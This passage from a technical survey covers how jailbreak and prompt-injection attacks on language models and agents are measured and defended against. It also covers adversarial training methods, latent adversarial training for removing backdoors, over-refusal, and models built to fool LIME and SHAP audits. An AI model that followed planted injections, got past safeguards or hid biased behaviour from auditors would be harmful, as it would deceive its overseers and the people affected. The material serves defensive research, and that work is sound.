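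Researchers have often compared attack success rates based on different numbers of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison in which a new attack scored 89% and an older one 31%. The new attack's result was chosen from 392 answers to each request, while the older attack had a single answer. In their own test, they put the 160 unaltered prompts to an older open model, Llama 2 7B, 50 times each. The judge recorded at least one success for 83% of the prompts, close to the 88% reported for the best jailbreak in the original comparison. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because some of the prompts were harmless and the judges weren't identical. Still, researchers who propose a new attack should show that it succeeds more often than repeating the unaltered prompt.

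Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a model never complies but the judge wrongly flags 1% of its answers, the measured success rate after 100 attempts per behaviour is 63%.

### Are these problems getting harder?

In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that work on the robustness of language models could go on for another decade without meaningful progress. They point out that even the narrow problem of defending against small changes to images remains largely unsolved, although research on it had advantages that research on chatbots lacks.

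They argue that the problem is less clearly defined for language models than for image models because "harmful" has no formal definition and nothing limits the attacker. Limiting changes to the input with a norm makes sense for images because the right answer depends on the original picture. But there are some answers a chatbot should never give, whatever the input, so any text is a legitimate attack. Some attacks are also trivial, and it is unclear whether a model has a weakness if it repeats a harmful passage that a user pasted in.

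Finding adversarial inputs is harder for language models than for image models because there is no precise loss to maximize and the search runs over discrete text. Automated attacks on image models reliably outperform human attackers, but in early 2025 people were still finding the worst failures in chatbots. Developers therefore lack a strong automated attack to train against and a bounded set of input changes for which they could prove a model robust.

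Language models are harder to evaluate than image models, partly because a strong attack may fool the judge that scores the answers as well as the model itself. A defence that filters answers with the same judge will get a perfect score because it blocks every answer the judge would mark as harmful. A model that refuses every request is safe but useless, so testers also have to measure usefulness, which is nearly as hard to define as safety. Companies also update their models without announcing it, which can make a test impossible to repeat.

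Rando and colleagues consider the reply that researchers have stopped studying toy problems and taken on real security, which was always this hard. They partly accept this, and suggest that each paper should state whether it demonstrates a real danger or studies a narrow problem that others can measure precisely. Another reply is that preventing jailbreaks is conceptually simpler than classifying images, since the model only has to avoid certain outputs in every context. They answer that the same dangerous knowledge can take many forms, so it is difficult even to check that a model never outputs it. A third reply is that newer models are harder to attack. They answer that average-case resistance has improved, but worst-case resistance has barely improved.

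Their argument about definitions seems the strongest, and it applies best to jailbreaks. It is weaker for attacks that make an AI agent do something, such as send money to the wrong account, because a program can check whether the money moved. The agent-designed attacks in *Claudini* suggest that the gap between human and automated attackers may also be closing.

### Fixed tests and attackers who adapt

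An attacker can plant instructions in the emails or web pages that an agent reads, which is called indirect prompt injection. Developers commonly test defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark with fixed, handwritten injections. A filter can block all of these by recognising their wording and still miss the same instructions in different words.

*AutoDojo* measures how much this matters. It keeps AgentDojo's tasks but has a language model rewrite each injection over six rounds. The attacker sees only whether an injection worked, with no access to the model's weights and no knowledge of which defence is running. Success means that the agent carried out the planted task. These are the success rates for four defences protecting an agent built on GPT-4o-mini:

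| Defence | Fixed injections | Adaptive injections |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% |

PIGuard looked perfect on the fixed test but was the second worst of these four defences once the attacker adapted. A low attack success rate can also come from the model rather than the defence. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the agent and no defence, the fixed injections succeeded only 0.3% of the time, so any defence would have looked excellent.

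The adaptive attack's success also depended on the user's request. It got past PIGuard 17.3% of the time when the request fully specified what to do, and 54.2% of the time when the user told the agent to do whatever a document said, probably because a planted instruction then looks like part of the job. Defences that restrict what an agent may do worked much better than those that look for suspicious text. Progent, DRIFT and ROPE kept the attack's success rate at or below 11% for every type of request. However, DRIFT reduced the GPT-4o-mini agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks by 18 percentage points. PIGuard and ProtectAI reduced the completion rate by a quarter to a half on every model, because they removed harmless text that the agent needed.

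The adaptive figures are lower bounds, because an attacker with more resources could run more than six rounds or study the defence itself. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported in October 2025 that adaptive attacks defeated most of twelve published defences. A fixed test remains useful for catching old weaknesses that return after an update. The fixed injections also succeeded more often against some weak defences than *AutoDojo*'s, which had to differ from their starting points. A tester should therefore run both and report the higher rate.

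### What a test report has to state

A reader can't interpret a success rate for a language model without knowing how the tester produced it. A credible report gives at least the following:

- The exact model version, the date, and any filters or instructions around the model, since a later update may change the result.
- The full list of target behaviours and a written rule for what counts as success. For a text classifier, the report should instead explain how people checked that the altered texts kept their labels.
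- The attacker's access and knowledge, the number of attempts for each behaviour, and whether the attacker could adapt to the defence. A gradient-based attack also needs the usual checks for gradient masking.
- The success rate after one attempt and after the full number, with the rates for individual behaviours. Two attacks are comparable only if they had the same number of attempts.
- The judge's error rates against human labels, measured separately for each model and each attack, as Chouldechova and colleagues recommend.
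- The model's performance on ordinary tasks with and without the defence, including how often it refuses harmless requests.
- The statistical uncertainty, especially when the measured rate is zero. If 100 independent attempts at one behaviour all fail, the true rate could still be almost 3% per attempt. At that rate, an attacker who made another 100 attempts would succeed at least once with a probability of about 95%.

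## Training language models to be robust

Adversarial training needs new attacks as the model learns, and attacks on text take far more computation than attacks on images. If an attacker can add 20 tokens to the end of a prompt and the vocabulary has 30,000 tokens, there are more than 10⁸⁹ possible endings. The usual automated search, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), ranks token swaps by the gradient, as HotFlip does, and repeatedly keeps the best one. A single GCG attack can take hundreds of thousands of model evaluations (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024, *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*).

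R2D2, another 2024 method, trains chat models on GCG suffixes and saves computation by updating the suffixes only every few training steps. Each adversarial example still takes 2,565 forward passes. One weight update on a batch of 256 examples takes about 26 minutes on one A100 graphics processor.

### Perturbing embeddings instead of words

Developers can avoid this search by attacking the tokens' embeddings. Embeddings can change by small amounts, so PGD works on them as it does on pixels. The training objective is the same as for images, except that it adds the perturbation δ to the embeddings.

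Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) applied adversarial training to word embeddings in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*. They proposed it only to reduce overfitting, not as a defence, because a perturbed embedding doesn't correspond to any word and an attacker normally can't reach the embeddings. A variant that also learns from unlabelled text cut the error rate on film reviews from 7.39% to about 5.9%. Random noise helped less. They had to keep the scale of the embeddings fixed, since a model could otherwise make them so large that a perturbation of size ε no longer mattered.

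*FreeLB*, by Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), applied the idea to transformers. For each batch, it works as follows:

1. Start from a small random perturbation of the embeddings.
2. Run the model and compute the gradient of the loss for both the embeddings and the weights.
3. Save the weights' gradient. Move the perturbation one step along the embeddings' gradient and pull it back inside the budget.
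4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are K saved gradients, then adjust the weights once using their average.

Standard PGD training updates the weights using only the final perturbation. FreeLB uses the perturbations from all K steps and needs almost no extra computation, because finding the embeddings' gradient already involves most of the calculations needed for the weights' gradient.

Adversarial training improved accuracy on ordinary text. On GLUE, a set of nine language-understanding tasks, FreeLB raised BERT's overall score from 78.3 to 79.4. It raised the score of RoBERTa, a stronger successor, from 88.5 to 88.8, using an ensemble of seven models. In *SMART*, Jiang, He and colleagues (2019) reported larger gains on some tasks. Their method penalises differences between the model's outputs on clean and perturbed embeddings, much as TRADES does for images, and also limits how much each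 update changes the outputs. On RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, it raised BERT's accuracy from 63.5% to 71.2%.

SMART's gain on RTE is weak evidence for adversarial training, because BERT still reached 70.8% when Jiang and colleagues removed the adversarial penalty. RTE has only about 2,500 training examples, and either part of SMART seems to be enough to limit overfitting. On MNLI, a similar task with 393,000 examples, SMART improved BERT's score by 1.1 points, but by only 0.3 without the adversarial penalty.

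### From embeddings to real text

Greater robustness in embedding space may not carry over to altered sentences. Zhu and colleagues searched the embedding space around RTE sentences for the perturbation that raised the loss most, and found that this maximum increase was typically about 40% smaller with FreeLB than with ordinary training. But adversarial training hardly helped on *Adversarial GLUE* (2021), a collection of altered GLUE sentences that people still label as before. RoBERTa scored 50.2% on it with ordinary training, 50.5% with FreeLB and 53.7% with SMART. DeBERTa, a newer model without adversarial training, scored 60.9%.

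One reason is that the budget is usually too small for a perturbation to reach another word. In the earlier two-number example, the embedding of "good" was (0.8, 0.2), which has a length of 0.82. A typical budget of 10% of that length is 0.08, but the nearest other word, "terrific", is 0.22 away. Once a budget applies, an attacker who perturbs embeddings is not strictly stronger than one who edits text, although Zhu and colleagues say otherwise.

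FreeLB did better in other tests. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (2021) found that a modified version withstood word substitution better than the other defences it compared, including newer ones. But in *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023), word-level attacks still cut the accuracy of FreeLB models from 95% to 47–52% on news topics and from 92% to 22–29% on film reviews. The true accuracy under attack is probably somewhat higher, since such attacks sometimes change the correct label. Developers who measure robustness only in embedding space will miss this weakness, so their tests have to include real altered text.

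### Continuous adversarial training for chat models

With chat models, the purpose of perturbing embeddings became defence. Xhonneux and colleagues' method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), starts from harmful requests x, each with a refusal y and a harmful answer ŷ. It holds the weights fixed and takes ten gradient steps to find the perturbation δ that makes ŷ most likely. It then adjusts the weights to lower

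loss = −log p(y | x + δ) + log p(ŷ | x + δ) − log p(y′ | x′),

where x + δ stands for the request with its embeddings perturbed, and x′ and y′ are an ordinary request and a good answer to it. The first term makes the refusal more likely under attack, and the second makes the harmful answer less likely. Without the third, the model could lower its loss by refusing everything. The second term can fall without limit, so CAT almost switches off each of the first two once it passes a cutoff.

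A related method, CAPO, measures how much more the model prefers the refusal than the original model did. This discourages large changes to the model, and it means the training data doesn't need to include ordinary conversations. Xhonneux and colleagues tested their methods on five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Training took 299 times fewer passes through the model than R2D2.

CAT also protected Zephyr-7B better than R2D2 did against PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the request. PAIR succeeded on 10% of harmful requests after CAT and 40% after R2D2, but it still succeeded often on two other models trained with CAT. With CAPO, none of the main attacks worked on Phi-3-Mini, but each test used only 40 harmful requests, so the true success rate could still be about 7%. Fine-tuning Gemma with CAPO but without the perturbations did not make it more robust,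 so the gain comes from the perturbations.

Xhonneux and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.99 between models' losses under embedding attacks and under GCG, and suggest using embedding attacks to predict loss under GCG. Their p-value implies that the correlation is based on about four models. Training with a larger attack budget made models more robust but less useful, as it does for image models.

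*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes MixAT, a later method that adds some token-level attacks to training on embedding attacks, with a similar running time. The paper also cites evidence that training on short adversarial suffixes protects against much longer ones, and that the length covered grows as the square of the training length. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) analyses a simplified transformer to explain why perturbing embeddings helps against adversarial prompts.

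### Perturbing hidden activations

Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs the numbers passed between a model's layers. Deeper layers represent text more abstractly, so a small change there may correspond to many differently worded attacks. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) perturbed four evenly spaced layers, each with its own ℓ2 budget, and only at the positions of the user's prompt. The attack again aims for a specific harmful answer.

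The table shows their results for Llama-3-8B, as percentages. Refusal training uses no perturbations, and the method in the last column perturbs both embeddings and hidden layers.

| | Original | Refusal training | With embedding and latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, PAIR | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Attack success, GCG | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Attack success, attacker writes the start of the answer | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
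| Attack success, many examples of compliance plus GCG | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| Harmless requests answered | 100 | 100 | 99.8 |
| MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam | 63.8 | 63.9 | 61.3 |

Training with the added attacks lowered the MMLU score by about 2.5 points and took nine times as many passes as refusal training. On Llama 2, the same method needed over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2 but only about 36 times less processor time, so pass counts overstate the time saved.

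The true success rates may be even lower, because Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that in some cases most of the "successes" the judge counted were false alarms. However, they also found prompts by hand that still got past the trained model. All their models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and they found the method sensitive to the choice of data, layers and budget.

LAT also helped remove backdoors, which are hidden triggers planted in a model to make it behave harmfully. Ordinary preference training on harmless answers barely weakened most of the five backdoors tested, but adding LAT made the models answer much more safely even with the trigger present. The knowledge behind harmful answers is harder to remove. When models had been trained to forget hazardous biology and cybersecurity, retraining them repeatedly on just two examples of the forgotten material restored about 75% of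 the lost performance if the forgetting had used ordinary methods, and 60% if it had used LAT.

### Over-refusal and narrow protection

A model can also score well against attacks because it refuses too much. Xhonneux and colleagues found that the R2D2 version of Zephyr refused "Tell me a story" but agreed when the user asked politely. It had learned to refuse commands, probably because nearly all the harmful requests in its training data were phrased as commands. The model also answered some harmful requests when they were phrased politely, so it was less useful and less safe than its scores suggested.

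Standard tests of usefulness can miss refusals of harmless requests. Developers usually run MMLU without the chat template, the formatting that marks which text comes from the user and which from the model, but R2D2's refusals appeared mainly with the template on. Some multiple-choice tests only compare the probabilities of the listed answers, so a model that would refuse the question can still get full marks. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore wrote 40 harmless requests in the same style as the harmful ones and counted refusals with the template on. CAT produced far fewer refusals than R2D2. Developers should also reword the harmful requests to check that the model isn't reacting to their grammar.

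Training against one kind of attack may leave a model open to others. In the Llama-3 results, refusal training made every attack in the table less successful except PAIR, which succeeded more often. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues isolated the effect of the adversarial text's position in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024). They trained spam classifiers of many sizes against GCG suffixes, then moved the adversarial text elsewhere in the input. When the text came 90% of the way through the input, large models kept most of their robustness and small models kept less. When it came at the start, no model was reliably protected. Tests can detect these failures only if they include positions and attack methods that the training left out.

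### Whether larger models are more robust

Size alone doesn't reliably protect a language model from attack. Howe and colleagues fine-tuned classifiers from the Pythia family, with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and attacked them with GCG. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. On a task that asked which of two words was longer, size made no difference.

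Larger Qwen2.5 chat models refused harmful requests more reliably under attack. Howe and colleagues think this is because those models have had safety training, from which large models learn more per example. When they adversarially trained classifiers, large ones needed fewer rounds than small ones to reach the same robustness, but more computation in total. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) compared seven chat models from five developers, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and found that size didn't predict robustness. The ranking also changed with how attack success was judged, so neither a model's size nor a ranking whose judging method hasn't been checked is a sound basis for choosing a robust model.

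### Whether longer reasoning helps

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a developer can let them write more. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI varied how much o1-preview and o1-mini reasoned, without any adversarial training for the tasks. When the rules were clear, more reasoning usually reduced the attack success rate towards zero. In such tasks, for example, attackers tried to make the models give a wrong answer to a sum or follow instructions planted in a web page. A little extra reasoning sometimes helped the attacker at first, perhaps because the model needed it to follow the attacker's more complicated instructions.

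Forty human testers attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. They needed 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, but the three levels in between were about equal, at 15.6 to 16.8. Prompts that had succeeded at other levels worked 36% of the time at the lowest level and 19% at the highest.

More reasoning didn't clearly help with ambiguous requests for harmful information. Robustness to 35 known jailbreaks rose almost steadily with reasoning, but when another language model devised its own attacks on similar requests, with up to 25 attempts at each, it soon succeeded at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to the scoring, because the attacker often removed the harmful intent from a request and the model was then marked as failing for giving information that its policy allowed. This explanation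 is plausible, but it leaves open how often the model broke its policy. It also means that although longer reasoning can help a model apply a rule, it can't compensate for the rule being vague.

An attacker may also try to make the model reason *less*. One such attack worked much better on o1-mini than on o1-preview. Developers can watch for it by flagging unusually short reasoning.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) confirmed in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* that extra reasoning also helps smaller open models, but only if attackers can't see it. When attackers could see the intermediate steps, more reasoning consistently made the models less robust, presumably because longer text has more places for harmful content to appear. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning helps most in models that are already fairly robust, for instance after adversarial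 training. Reasoning therefore works better as an addition to adversarial training than as a replacement for it.

### What has survived adaptive attacks

Adversarial training has lowered attack success even when the attacker searches against the finished model. Howe and colleagues ran the GCG attack separately on every test input. Five rounds of training cut its success rate on several tasks from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. The trained models also resisted a stronger version of the attack used in training.

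Claims of near-complete robustness are much less well supported, because attacks kept succeeding more often as the attacker used more computation. At every model size tested, when the defender doubled the computation used for adversarial training, the attacker needed less than double the computation to maintain a 2% success rate. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues think defenders could eventually have the advantage, but they are extrapolating from classifiers trained with GCG. Training on embeddings or hidden layers takes less computation and might improve the defender's position, but they didn't test it.

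Recent commercial models show a similar gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests and counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five judge models agreed. Fixed ways of disguising a request almost never worked, and most of the remaining successes came from attacks that adapt after each failure. The two kinds of attack used against all three models succeeded 2.72% of the time against Fable 5, 5.76% against Opus 4.8 and 8.19% against Fable 5.1, the newest of the three. The study tested finished models, so it can't separate the effect of adversarial training from that of other safety measures. A good result for one version may not hold for the next, so developers still have to repeat the adaptive tests each time.

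## Testing whether an explanation can be manipulated

Developers often use saliency maps to check whether a model relies on sensible evidence. An attacker can sometimes change the map without changing the prediction, and robust accuracy doesn't measure this. The attacker may be an outsider who alters an input, or a developer who builds a model to look better in an audit than it is.

### How the methods compute an explanation

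Write S for the logit of the predicted class. Four methods come up most often in this research:

- *Plain gradient.* Each pixel's score is the size of its slope as a share of the total, |∂S/∂xᵢ| / Σ|∂S/∂xⱼ|. It measures how much a tiny change to that pixel would move the logit.
- *Integrated gradients.* This method averages the slope along a straight line from a baseline b, such as a black image, to the input: (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂S/∂xᵢ(b + t(x − b)) dt. The scores add up to S(x) − S(b). With a black baseline, a black pixel always scores zero.
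- *LIME* and *SHAP.* Neither needs gradients. Both query the model f on many altered copies z of the input, fit a simple linear model g to the outputs, and use g's weights as the scores. They minimise Σ [f(z) − g(z)]² · π(z) + Ω(g), where π sets how much each copy counts and Ω penalises complicated models.

LIME makes copies of the input with random noise added and gives more weight to copies closer to the original. SHAP replaces some of the features with values from background data. It sets the weights π so that each feature's score approximates its Shapley value, which is the average change in the output when that feature is added, taken over every possible order of adding the features one at a time.

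Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every method of this kind depends on assumptions, such as the choice of baseline. They cite a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Disagreement between two methods is therefore normal and isn't by itself a sign of manipulation.

### Changing the map but not the label

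Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, turned the usual attack around. With I(x) for the saliency map and D for a measure of how much it changes, their attacker solves

maximise D( I(x), I(x + δ) ) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and the same predicted class.

The attack uses PGD with one of three objectives: lowering the scores of the most important pixels, moving the map's centre of mass as far as possible, or raising the scores in a region the attacker chooses. A ReLU network's gradient is constant within each linear region, so the second derivatives that PGD needs to change the map are zero. Ghorbani and colleagues replaced ReLU with softplus, a smooth approximation, while computing the attack, much as BPDA does for rounding. They then tested the altered images on the original network.

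One study tested attacks on the explanations for 512 ImageNet photographs that a small convolutional network classified correctly. It measured how many of the 1,000 pixels that an explanation ranked as most important stayed in the top 1,000. Random changes of 8/255 to every pixel left less than 30% of them there, whether the explanation came from plain gradients, integrated gradients or DeepLIFT. The attacks left far fewer there with changes of the same maximum size. In one example, the network still recognised a trailer truck, but the explanation highlighted a cloud above it. Integrated gradients was the hardest method to attack.

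The random-noise result overstates how much the maps changed. The top 1,000 pixels are only about 2% of the image, and if each moved by one pixel, the overlap could fall to zero while the map looked the same. Ghorbani and colleagues found that noise left the overall shape of the maps mostly intact, and that the shift in the centre of mass was the measure that best matched visible changes.

Influence functions, which explain a prediction by listing the training images that affected it most, can also be manipulated. On a task of telling roses from sunflowers, a change of 8/255 to the input image left on average only two of the original top five training images in the top five.

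#### Steering the map to a chosen picture

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that an attacker can choose almost the whole map. Given a target map hₜ, they used gradient descent to find an altered image x′ that minimises

‖h(x′) − hₜ‖² + γ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖²,

where h is the explanation method, f gives the network's outputs and γ sets how strongly the attack must preserve them. A photograph of a dog ended up with the map of a cat. Another photograph's map displayed the words "this explanation was manipulated".

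The attack worked on six explanation methods, each tested on 100 ImageNet images. The network gave every altered image the same label as the original, and its output typically changed by only about 0.001. The altered images looked almost the same as the originals, but the attack had no fixed limit on how much it could change an image, so its success can't be compared directly with results for attacks limited to 8/255.

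Newer models have the same weakness. *eXIAA* (2025) reports that a vision transformer's predictions withstood noise better than a ResNet-18's, but that its explanations were not correspondingly more robust. Babadi and Karimipour (2026), in *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, attacked heatmaps that show which parts of an image CLIP matches to a text. The overlap between the regions highlighted before and after the attack, measured as the area they share divided by the area they cover together, fell to 0.45–0.55 on ImageNet but only to 0.73–0.87 on Flickr30k, a set of captioned photographs. If the regions are equal in size, roughly two thirds of the highlighted area stayed in place on ImageNet and about nine tenths on Flickr30k. Babadi and Karimipour call their attack grey-box, although it uses the model's gradients.

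### Why a small change can move the map

For a smooth model, a small perturbation changes the gradient by approximately

∇S(x + δ) − ∇S(x) ≈ Hδ,

where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives and measures how sharply the function curves. A linear model has H = 0, so nobody can attack its gradient map by altering the input.

A one-layer model shows how much curvature matters. Let the output be softplus(wᵀx), with softplus(t) = (1/β) log(1 + e^{βt}). The larger the sharpness β, the more closely softplus resembles ReLU. The Hessian is

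H = β · s(1 − s) · wwᵀ, with s = 1/(1 + e^{−βwᵀx}).

Since s(1 − s) is never more than 1/4, the gradient changes by at most (β‖w‖²/4) · ‖δ‖. If ‖w‖ = 2, this bound is 10‖δ‖ at a sharpness of 10 and ‖δ‖ at a sharpness of 1, so a perturbation of length 0.05 can change the gradient by at most 0.5 and 0.05 respectively. ReLU has no such bound because its gradient jumps from zero to w at the bend, so an arbitrarily small step across the bend changes the gradient by ‖w‖ = 2.

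In this model the gradient always points along w, so only its length changes. With more neurons its direction can change as well, which alters the map. This happens even in the two-input network from the section on proofs, whose score is h₂ − h₁ − 0.58, with h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂). The table gives the share of the explanation that each method assigns to the first and second input, at two points on opposite sides of the bend in h₁. The baseline is (0, 0).

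| | At (0.41, 0.40) | At (0.39, 0.41) |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Plain gradient | 0% / 100% | 50% / 50% |
| Gradient with softplus, β = 10 | 24% / 76% | 27% / 73% |
| Gradient with softplus, β = 1 | 14% / 86% | 14% / 86% |
| Integrated gradients | 0% / 100% | 49% / 51% |
| Shapley values | 25% / 75% | 24% / 76% |

The two points differ by at most 0.02 in either input and have the same score, yet the plain gradient assigns the first input no credit at one point and half the credit at the other. Integrated gradients also jumps, because the whole line from the baseline to each point lies on one side of the bend. In a large network that line usually crosses many bends and averaging smooths them out, which may be why the method was harder to attack. Shapley values hardly change because they depend on outputs rather than slopes.

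Dombrowski and colleagues prove a general version for softplus networks. If an attacker moves an input along a surface of constant output, the gradient's direction changes by at most the surface's largest curvature times the distance moved. That curvature is at most proportional to β. They therefore suggest leaving the model unchanged but computing its explanations with softplus at a β of about 1. This largely restored the original maps of manipulated images, and it still helped when the attacker targeted the smoothed explanation directly. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of 10 to 50 noisy copies, gave similar protection but required more computation.

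The table also shows a drawback of smoothing. At (0.41, 0.40), the smoothed gradient gives the first input 14% of the credit, while the real network's gradient gives it none. Developers can also reduce curvature through training, as *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) proposes.

### Explanations of text classifiers

*Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers* (Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that changes word-level explanations by replacing words with synonyms. The attack first masks each word in turn to find which ones affect the explanation most. It then tries up to 15 synonyms for each of those words and keeps the one that changes the explanation most without changing the predicted label. It needs only the model's outputs and explanations.

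The attack worked on plain gradients, integrated gradients and attention weights, across five datasets and six kinds of model. The attention weights of transformers were more robust than those of an older design. A fixed list of word swaps, such as replacing "good" with "decent", also had some effect on models the attacker had never queried.

Some of these swaps change the meaning, as they do in attacks on predictions. In one news item the attack replaced "rumsfeld" with "clinton", and the explanation might reasonably change when the text names a different politician. Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers*, therefore divide the change in the explanation by the change in the text:

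k = max over altered texts of (distance between explanations) / (distance between texts),

counting only texts with the same predicted class. A high k means that a slight rewording can overturn the explanation. They changed "press the delete key" to "hit the delete key", which left almost no correlation between the two explanations, for a k of 30. The earlier attack produced "newspaper the delete key", with a k of only 1.1.

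Some evidence suggests that explanations can resist manipulation. *Robustness of Explanation Methods for NLP Models* (2022) found that deleting the least important word substantially changed integrated gradients in only 7% of sentences, but deleting that word is a weak test.

### Models built to pass an audit

An auditor who wants to know whether a model discriminates may look at which features its explanations rank highest. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built models that defeat this check. Each one combines a biased classifier f, which decides purely by race or gender, with a harmless classifier ψ:

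e(x) = f(x) if x looks like a real record, and ψ(x) otherwise.

The attack works because LIME and SHAP mostly query records that don't exist. LIME's noise might produce a defendant with 2.4 previous convictions, and SHAP might combine one person's age with another's much longer time in prison. A standard classifier trained on real and altered records learned to tell them apart. The model uses this distinction to discriminate against real people but not when LIME or SHAP queries it with altered records.

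The table shows how often the attack moved the top rank from race or gender to a harmless feature. The last column shows how often the version built against SHAP made the same decision as the biased classifier on real records. The version built against LIME made the same decision on every real record.

| Data | LIME fooled | SHAP fooled | Same decisions, SHAP version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending risk, 6,172 defendants | 100% | 84% | 91% |
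| Crime rates, 1,994 communities | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Credit, 1,000 applicants | 91% | 85% | 80% |

SHAP was harder to fool, and hiding the bias from it also made the model somewhat less biased. When the harmless classifier used two features instead of one, the attack removed race from SHAP's top rank for only 67% of defendants and 71% of communities. Even so, an auditor who relied on either method would usually have missed a model that used only race. Comparing the model's decisions for different groups of real people would have revealed the bias, because the attack has to preserve those decisions.

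A developer can also manipulate gradient-based explanations. Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, merged a BERT classifier with a small second network. They trained the second network to have very large gradients at irrelevant words while giving every class the same probability, so that it barely affected predictions. The merged sentiment model made the same prediction as the original 99% of the time, but the plain gradient ranked the first word as most important in 99.5% of reviews, compared with 8.3% for the original model.

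The manipulation had little effect on integrated gradients, which ranked the first word highest in only 2.8% of reviews. Its scores have to add up to a difference in the model's outputs, and the second network hardly changed those outputs. But when Wang and colleagues also trained the original model to have small gradients, integrated gradients ranked the first word highest in 47.8% of reviews. They recommend using several explanation methods that differ as much as possible, since it is unclear whether one model can make all of them misleading.

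### When the explanation ought to change

An explanation that changes after an attack may still be correct. Ghorbani and colleagues argue that their saliency maps accurately show the network's sensitivity at both the original and the attacked image, and that the maps differ because the network's behaviour changes so quickly between the two. On this view, a stability test that penalises the explanation method is penalising it for a property of the network.

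*Rethinking Robustness* (Kiourti, Singh and colleagues, December 2025) proposes a method intended to separate the two. The method compares explanations only between inputs that the model treats as similar, meaning that the predicted class's logit differs by no more than a set amount. It trains a generator for each image to produce such inputs, then averages the distance between the explanations.

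They tested this on pairs of networks, one well trained and one stopped early, such as two CIFAR-10 networks with 83.9% and 56.9% accuracy. Their measure ranked the explanation methods in the same order for both networks in each pair. An older measure, which compares nearby training images, ranked them differently within a pair. On CIFAR-10, it placed integrated gradients last for the well-trained network and fourth for the one stopped early.

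A consistent ranking is useful, but it doesn't prove that the measure is right. Kiourti and colleagues let the logit differ by up to 5, which can change the odds of the predicted class by a factor of about 148, so the model's outputs may not be very similar. Their measure is also an average, which can hide the rare input that an attacker would look for. Even similar outputs don't guarantee similar reasoning. Dombrowski and colleagues kept the outputs almost constant and could still substantially change the explanation map.

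A more direct check on the two-input network is to remove each input and measure how much the score falls. Setting the first input to zero lowers the score by 0.40 at the first point and 0.39 at the second. Setting the second input to zero lowers it by 0.80 at both. The plain gradient was right about tiny steps, but its jump from 0% to 50% doesn't reflect any real change in how much the model depends on the first input. Someone who asks which part of an X-ray led to a diagnosis usually wants to know how much the model depends on each part, so for that person the explanation has failed.

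### A test procedure

A tester can combine these lessons as follows:

1. State who might manipulate the explanation. For an outsider, set a perturbation budget and require the label and the output scores to stay nearly the same.
2. Fix the explanation method and all its settings, including the baseline or background data. Run LIME or SHAP several times on the same input, because their random sampling can change the result without an attack.
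3. Measure how much random changes of the allowed size alter the explanation.
4. Attack the explanation directly, using softplus in place of ReLU to get useful gradients. If the system smooths its explanations, attack the smoothed version.
5. Report the worst result for each input, with at least two measures. Top-k overlap shows whether the highest-scoring features stayed the same, rank correlation covers the whole map, and the shift in the centre of mass shows whether the highlighted area moved. For text, report k and have people check that the meaning survived.
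6. Measure faithfulness before and after the attack, by removing random groups of features and checking whether their total score predicts the drop in the output.
7. If the developer might be the adversary, compare several kinds of explanation and examine the model's decisions on real data.

Step 6 matters because a method can be stable but uninformative. For example, a map that always highlights the centre of the image would pass every stability test. Kiourti and colleagues found that SmoothGrad was the second most stable method they tested but had the lowest faithfulness, while integrated gradients was less stable but more faithful.

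The procedure needs some changes for explanations that aren't maps. A feature visualisation is an image generated to activate a chosen neuron strongly. It depends on the model rather than on any particular input, so the tester should concentrate on changes to the model. A score for a learned concept, such as "stripes", depends on both the model and the input. The tester can attack it through the input as in step 4 and measure how far the score moves while the prediction stays the same.

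## Whether robust training makes explanations more reliable

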